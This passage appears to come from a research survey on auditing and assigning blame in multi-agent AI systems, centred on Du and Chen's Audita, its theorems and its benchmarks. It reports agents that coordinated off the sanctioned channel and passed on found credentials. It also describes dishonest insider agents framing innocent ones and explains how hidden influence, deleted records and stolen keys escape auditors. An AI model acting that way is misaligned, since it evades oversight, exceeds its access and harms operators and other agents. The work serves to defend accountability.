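PeerReview looks for any deviation from the protocol that affects a correct node. Küsters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, gave a more general definition that starts from a goal, such as "the company pays the amount on the invoice". A judge, which can be a person or a program, examines the evidence and must meet two conditions:

- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol, except with negligible probability.
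- Completeness: if the goal fails because of misbehaviour, the judge blames at least one party that misbehaved.

Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a judge can be fair by blaming nobody or catch every culprit by blaming everybody. The definition also separates accountability from verifiability, which requires only that somebody can detect that the goal was not met. Somebody can detect the overpayment by comparing the payment with the purchase order, but accountability requires evidence that identifies a party at fault.

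Küsters and colleagues applied the definition to protocols for signing contracts, voting and auctions. They found unexpected weaknesses, including one that made a protocol unusable in practice, and proposed a repair.

Completeness doesn't require the judge to find every culprit. Künnemann, Garg and Backes (2021), in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting*, proved that finding every culprit is impossible in general, because dishonest parties can make their behaviour depend on each other. They also argue that PeerReview's guarantees depend on monitoring all participants, which is unrealistic when parties can communicate privately. A web server, for example, can't know whether two of its visitors are in contact elsewhere.

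### What works for language-model agents

Signed messages, acknowledgements and comparisons of commitments also work for agents, because the software around the model can handle them. Signature verification works the same way whether a person, a program or a language model wrote the message.

Du and Chen apply these methods in their 2026 auditing system for AI agents and robots. Each message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of its intended effect. A separate recorder adds delivery receipts and seals the record at regular intervals. The auditor can tell that a message is missing from the record if another message cites it.

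Du and Chen treat a citation as an admission that the author acted because of the cited message. A language model's citation is just a declared link, the weakest kind of provenance evidence, and the signature proves only that the agent claimed to have acted because of that message.

Equivocation also needs a narrower definition for agents. A language model can honestly give two different answers to the same question, so contradictory messages don't prove bad faith. But two signed versions of the same log entry show misconduct or a serious fault by whoever keeps the log, because ordinary software rather than the model assigns the entry numbers and computes the hashes.

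Exact replay is as hard here as when an operator reruns a pipeline to find a cause, and Du and Chen rely on it only when they control the model, the tools and the server. For models that a provider hosts, where a single mismatch between the replay and the record does not prove misbehavior, they replay the run repeatedly and report a confidence interval and a measure of how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

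Many runs together can still provide evidence of misbehavior. Suppose a vendor says its invoice-reading agent uses a particular model, and tests show that this model misreads 2% of invoices. One misreading is consistent with the vendor's statement. But if the agent misreads 10 of the next 100 similar invoices, the vendor is probably running something else, because the stated model would make at least that many errors in only about one in 29,000 such batches. The operator would have good grounds to end the contract, but still couldn't tell whether a particular error came from bad luck or from a cheaper model.

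Even an exact replay would not expose the reader's original mistake. PeerReview defines correct behaviour as whatever the reference implementation does. If the reader runs the agreed model with the agreed prompt and misreads 1,250 as 12,500, the reference copy will misread it too. The outputs will match, so PeerReview will treat the reader as correct. Replay can still catch a vendor that secretly changed the prompt or switched models.

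Haeberlen and colleagues note that, in ordinary software, an action can violate the intent behind a protocol without violating the protocol itself. The gap between protocol and intent is much wider for language models, because nobody can write down the correct response to every request.

Majority voting doesn't prove that an agent misbehaved. Lamport and colleagues point out that it relies on all working processors giving the same output for the same input. Competent agents may give different outputs, and agents with a shared bias may agree on a wrong answer, as in Arslan's supply chain.

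A more practical option is to check the log against a few explicit rules, such as "the payment must equal the amount on the purchase order". PeerReview lets auditors replace the replay with a direct check against a written specification. Witnesses that check such rules can be ordinary programs, which don't share the agents' biases and take little compute. Du and Chen's registered duties serve the same purpose.

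Rules cover only situations that somebody foresaw. In other situations, an operator can at least record who requested each action so that people can judge it later. Künnemann and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a doctor requests the records of another doctor's patient. The request is unusual but may be justified in an emergency, so the system grants it immediately and keeps the signed request in case the doctor has to explain it.

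## Can an innocent agent be framed when the records are intact?

Signatures and sealed logs can stop one company from rewriting the record of what another company's agent did, but they can't stop an agent from arranging events so that an innocent agent really becomes a cause of the harm. Du and Chen designed their 2026 auditing system, Audita, with both threats in mind, and they show that a dishonest insider can do this to an agent that followed the rules. But Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own recorded conduct broke a duty, and an insider can't forge such a breach.

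### How Audita reaches a verdict

Audita combines signed messages, causal analysis and duties in one procedure:

1. Each agent signs its messages, citing those it is acting on and stating the effect it intends. The system rejects commands without citations, and every company involved can keep a copy of the sealed record's Merkle root.
2. Audita certifies a message if its signature, citations, delivery receipts and seal all pass their checks. It sets aside messages that fail a check and lists those that are missing.
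3. The operator defines the failure as a condition that a program can test, such as "the payment differs from the purchase order". Audita then follows the citations back from the failure.
4. It drops any message whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the failure. This step clears an approver whose approval arrived after the money had gone.
5. It applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to the remaining messages, and to actions that a duty required but nobody took. This gives each agent's degree of responsibility.
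6. It reruns the events without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of failure falls by a set margin.
7. For each agent, it reports duty, breach, causation and harm as separate findings.

When exact replay isn't possible, as with a hosted model, Audita compares *n* reruns of the original events with *n* reruns without the suspected cause. To keep the chance of a false report to at most α, it requires the observed failure rate to fall by at least

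δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / (2*n*)),

where δ is the set margin. With 20 reruns of each version and α = 5%, the second term is 66 percentage points. A correction that cut the failure rate from 90% to 25% would therefore just miss the threshold, even with a margin of zero. With 100 reruns of each version, the term falls to 30 points. The rule would rather miss a cause than accuse an innocent agent.

### Duties that a program can check

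A program must be able to check each duty using only the agent's own certified conduct, including any failure to send a required message, and the certified messages the agent had received. The program can't use the right answer to the task or anything other agents say about the agent afterwards.

In the invoice example, the company could require the checker to approve a payment only if it matches the purchase order. The checker approved 13,750 dollars, although the order came to 1,375. If the record shows that the checker had the order, a program can detect the breach by comparing the two numbers. A program can just as easily check whether the currency tool fulfilled its duty to multiply the amount it receives by the exchange rate, which it did. The payer's accusation against the tool doesn't change this finding.

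*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to compensation. A provider promises how its agent will behave and leaves a deposit. If an independent verifier confirms that the agent broke the promise, the affected user receives money from the deposit.

### Turning an innocent agent into a cause

Suppose an office worker secretly decides to break a window if and only if a colleague says good morning. The colleague says it, and the worker breaks the window. The window would not have been broken without the greeting, so the greeting passes the but-for test for a cause.

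A dishonest agent can frame an innocent one by making its own harmful conduct depend on a message that the innocent agent sends in the ordinary course of its work. Every signature is valid and nobody has altered the record. Replay correctly shows that the harm would not have happened without that message.

Du and Chen also describe a subtler case, in which the harm was going to happen whatever the victim did. The insider changes its own behavior so that the outcome depends on the victim. Undoing that change would not prevent the harm, so the change is not a cause of it. An investigator who looks only for causes of the harm will therefore identify the victim but not the insider.

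Better logging doesn't solve this, because the log is already accurate. Du and Chen argue that PeerReview would also miss such an attack, since it detects departures from a protocol and the insider can attack without departing from it.

### What an insider still cannot do

Du and Chen prove five theorems about the limits of such attacks and of auditing. Their guarantees assume that the operator can rerun the system exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. Under these assumptions, the guarantees hold however malicious the key owners are, even if they work together.

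The central theorem is that, if every duty is checkable, Audita finds an agent culpable only when the agent's own certified conduct broke one of its duties. The colleague who said good morning was a cause of the broken window but broke no rule, so the strongest finding against them is involvement. The proof is short because the definitions already rule out any other basis for finding an agent culpable, and Du and Chen describe it as "sound by careful construction".

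This protects an agent only as long as it fulfills its duties. If an insider's misleading input tricks the agent into breaking a duty, the breach is still the agent's own, and Audita can find the agent culpable. An agent is fully protected only if it complies with its duties on every possible input, which is a demanding requirement for a language model.

Another theorem covers framing by insiders. Someone must declare, before the incident or openly during the investigation, a standard for how each agent should have behaved, such as the vendor's own agent with an unmodified prompt. If the insiders' departures from this standard made a rule-abiding agent more of a cause of the incident, a minimal set of those departures always explains the increase. Audita can list this set in a certificate, which anyone able to replay the run can check, and grade each insider's part in the framing. A different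 standard can produce a different certificate.

Audita's certificate identifies who created extra responsibility for an innocent party. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) instead considers harms for which no individual is responsible. Suppose two factories each dump enough pollutant to kill the fish in a river. Neither could have saved the fish alone, so neither is individually responsible for killing them. But if the first factory had held back, the second would have been clearly responsible, so the first is responsible for this gap in responsibility.

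Insiders might attack the certificate itself by making a harmless departure from the standard look like an attempt at framing. A further theorem extends the central guarantee to this case. An agent is culpable of framing only if its departure also broke one of its own duties. However, an insider who frames someone without breaking any duty will appear in the certificate but not be found culpable.

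Deleting evidence doesn't fully clear a culprit either. Suppose two approvals were each enough to release a payment, so each approver has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If someone deletes one approval, Audita can no longer rule out that the other approver acted alone, so it reports that approver's responsibility as between 1/2 and 1. The theorem guarantees that if a deletion lowers a culprit's minimum responsibility, the original value stays within the reported range and the report shows whose messages are missing. This holds only if the recorder sealed the messages and their authors' identities before the deletion.

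### Why no such rule catches every honest error

The remaining theorem sets a limit on every auditor that works only from the record. As long as agents can make honest mistakes, no standard can clear every agent that followed its duties and also condemn every agent whose wrong output caused harm. If the reader agent follows all its duties but misreads 1,250 euros as 12,500, and the error causes harm, the standard would have to both clear and condemn it.

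The company could try to avoid this by registering a duty to report the invoice amount correctly. To check that duty, it would need a program that reads invoices correctly, and it could use that program instead of the reader. Du and Chen prove a general version of this for tasks in which a compliant agent could plausibly give any answer. A standard that caught every harmful wrong answer without condemning compliant agents would itself have to determine which answers are right.

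Duties work best where checking is much easier than doing the task, as with the comparison against the purchase order. If these were the only duties, Audita would report that the reader and the checker both caused the overpayment but only the checker breached a duty. The operator would still have to fix the reader.

### Results on live failures

Du and Chen tested Audita on a pipeline that solved school mathematics problems. A planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier all ran Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that was already old by 2026. The researchers planted faults and used replay to establish the true causes. They measured responsibility error, the distance between the reported and true degrees of responsibility, where 0 is a perfect match.

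| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Model judge that reads the whole log | 0.589 |
| Replay with one step changed at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with access to the right answers | 0.170 |
| Audita, without access to the right answers | 0.159 |

An operator could deploy only the version without the right answers. It did at least as well as the other because Audita, when given the answers, blames solvers for honest errors, which the benchmark does not count as culpable.

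Part of Audita's lead over the judge comes from how the benchmark defines responsibility. The true scores assume the same duties that Audita applies, and without those duties Audita does no better than single-step replay. The judge also had to name one culprit, although most failures had at least two. In 138 of 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. Du and Chen report a range of 95% to 98% across their three sets of failures, but the count for one set, 43 of 47, is 91%.

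Audita's lead over Shapley values was smaller and did not hold for every model. When the pipeline ran on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, Shapley values had an error of 0.041, compared with 0.111 for Audita.

### Accidents with no culprit

Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a test set of more than 1,000 incidents with known causes in a simulated robot facility. They based most of the incident types on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those records described an accident with two causes that were each sufficient to produce it, so they took that type from legal and philosophical writing.

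Audita's error was 0 on every type of incident. A separate program calculated the right answers from the same definitions Audita uses, so the result shows that Audita applies those definitions correctly. Engineers or courts might still assign responsibility differently.

Some pairs of incidents had identical transcripts. In one incident of each pair, either of two commands was enough to cause the harm. In the other, a lock stopped the second command from taking effect. A method that uses only the transcript must give both incidents the same verdict, so it will always be wrong about one of them.

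In 300 further cases, an outside event caused the accident and no agent was to blame. Audita blamed nobody, but model judges named an agent in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "NONE". Arslan's auditor accused nobody in thousands of defect-free cases in which no agent had raised an alarm. The models and tasks differed, which may explain the different results, but the judges may also have named an agent because they had a real accident to explain, while nothing had gone wrong in Arslan's cases.

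Judges also tend to overlook an agent that failed to act. In 74 simulated accidents, a robot struck a maintenance worker because an agent had failed to issue a required halt. The other agents' commands all complied with their duties. Audita blamed only the omission. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers included the silent agent in the list of suspects.

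### Results against forgers and insiders

Du and Chen measured the value of signatures by making the same forgeries in a signed record and in an unsigned copy. The forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts on the unsigned copy but in none on the signed record, where every forged message failed its checks and the verdict did not change.

An auditor can't rely on reading logs to spot forgeries. Dai and colleagues made one careful alteration in each of 115 agent logs. The best of three models at spotting the alterations flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

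Deletions did more damage than forgeries in Du and Chen's tests, but in all 450 cases the reported range still contained the true degree of responsibility, and Audita identified who wrote the missing messages.

The insider attacks made a rule-abiding agent a full cause of the harm in all 600 incidents. Audita never found the victim culpable, and each time it produced a certificate that named the attacker. In 330 further attacks on the certificate, Audita named the true attacker every time and never found the intended scapegoat culpable. Du and Chen derived these attacks from their own theorems, so the results confirm that the software meets its guarantees. An independent attacker might find a weakness that the theorems don't cover.

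### Who writes the duties

When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore strongly influences who can be blamed. A vendor could negotiate a duty so weak that its agent can hardly breach it, and an agent with no duties can't be culpable. An operator should agree on the duties with its vendors before the first failure and attach them to every verdict.

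### When Audita's conditions fail

Audita loses its advantage when an operator has only a log and can't rerun the events. Du and Chen tested a reduced version on the 184 logs in Who&When. It identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases, while the same model, used as a judge in three ways, scored between 41.3% and 51.1%. It identified the right step in 32.1% of cases, compared with 25.5% to 33.7% for the judges.

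Even where replay is possible, the exact search for causes is slow for large incidents. The search time roughly doubled with each extra candidate cause, from about one second with 8 candidates to 62 seconds with 14. Du and Chen have also not tested Audita on physical robots or commercial agent systems.

Few operators have the signed messages that Audita needs. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), messages in the A2A protocol have no fields for protecting their integrity. Signing them would take little space, since a signed message in Audita's tests added 393 bytes to the record.

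Influence outside the recorded channel is harder to deal with. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated shared over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the AI evaluation group METR. An auditor who could see only the approved channel would have missed all of that coordination.

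Du and Chen measured the effect of such gaps by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the recorded channel. Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility but did not over-blame any agent in 1,200 cases. Hidden influence therefore let guilty agents escape without putting innocent ones at risk, and an investigator would need other evidence to catch the guilty. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes signed actions for agents in China, accepts the same limit for harm outside its protocol.

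Stolen keys are more dangerous to innocent agents. A thief with an agent's key could sign a message that breaks that agent's duty, and Audita would blame the agent. When agents share a key, a signature can't show which of them acted. OpenAI's report on the message-board incident describes many workloads sharing one credential, and agents passing on credentials they had found.

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that relies less on the agents. Separate witness programs hold the keys and record every model call, tool call, message, memory change and delegation. An investigator may name a company as responsible only if replay supports the claim and independent witnesses in different organisations corroborate it. If the search finds no cause, the report states the limits of the search and doesn't declare anyone innocent. Audita does issue exonerations, but Du and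 Chen say these depend on the certified evidence.

Sardianos and colleagues are especially concerned about agents that dilute blame by spreading a harmful act among interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. They propose an index to detect this:

(*V* − sum of all *v*) / *V*.

*V* is how much the probability of harm falls when the investigator removes all the agents together, and *v* is how much it falls when the investigator removes only one. If either of two approvals is enough for the harm to occur, removing one has no effect and the index is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If removing either of two agents would have prevented the harm, the index is (1 − 2)/1 = −1.

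The index can also be high because of ordinary backups, which operators install so that no single agent is essential. Sardianos and colleagues have not tested the index or built the system. Under Audita, ten interchangeable approvers would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/10, but any approver that broke a duty would still be culpable.
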